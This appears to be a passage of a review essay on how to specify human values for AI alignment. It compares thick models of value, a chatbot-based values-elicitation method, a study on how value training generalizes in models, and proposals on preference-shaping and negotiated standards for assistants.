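Developers often write values down in plain language, which Edelman and colleagues think has its own problems. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the system should give them, refuse, or explain the ideas. When asked for their values, people may also reply with political slogans. Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which place requirements on what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but leave people free to hold different values.

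Their main example is a method that Klingefjord and colleagues published in 2024. A chatbot asks people how ChatGPT should respond to someone in a difficult situation, such as a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and leaves out anything they want only as a means to something else. One person began by citing the Bible and ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to older people she trusts. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the method uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest in each situation.

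In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. This is evidence that people accept the method, which matters if a group has to live with the outcome, but not that the answers describe their values accurately. To test that, researchers could check whether the answers predict what people do or endorse months later. The chatbot may also influence the answers, a danger that Edelman and colleagues raise about long conversations with AI systems. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent.

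A test on AI models supports their doubts about plain text. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each affected the models' behaviour on 66 values. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the two values predicted this better (0.45). But the result is also a reason for caution about thick models, because they still rely on descriptions of values, although more structured ones.

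Smart and colleagues would look to anthropology instead. They cite David Graeber's idea that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form that their society recognises. Applying it would presumably require studying particular communities in depth, which would take much longer than collecting comparisons. Smart and colleagues outline this alternative but don't test it. It could also be hard to apply consistently, since pairs of their raters agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper treated values as thick or thin.

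### When the preference itself is in doubt

Better models and evidence can't settle whether a helper should give people what they prefer. Suppose a video app shows a woman nothing but short clips until she no longer wants to watch anything else. It can now satisfy her preferences perfectly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that if satisfying preferences is the only aim, we can't distinguish an app that respects her choices from one that has shaped them. Using her earlier preferences instead wouldn't work in general, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

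Expected utility theory restricts how a person's preferences fit together but not what she ultimately wants, so it doesn't help here. Tan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent and widely accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems aim at competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer.

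These two proposals conflict if people negotiate a standard that falls below those limits. Defending the first requires saying whose agreement counts, and defending the second requires saying why an AI system should obey an unjust law. Data about choices can't answer either question. Preferences still matter under both proposals, because an assistant booking a woman's train has to know whether she would rather arrive early or travel in a quiet carriage.
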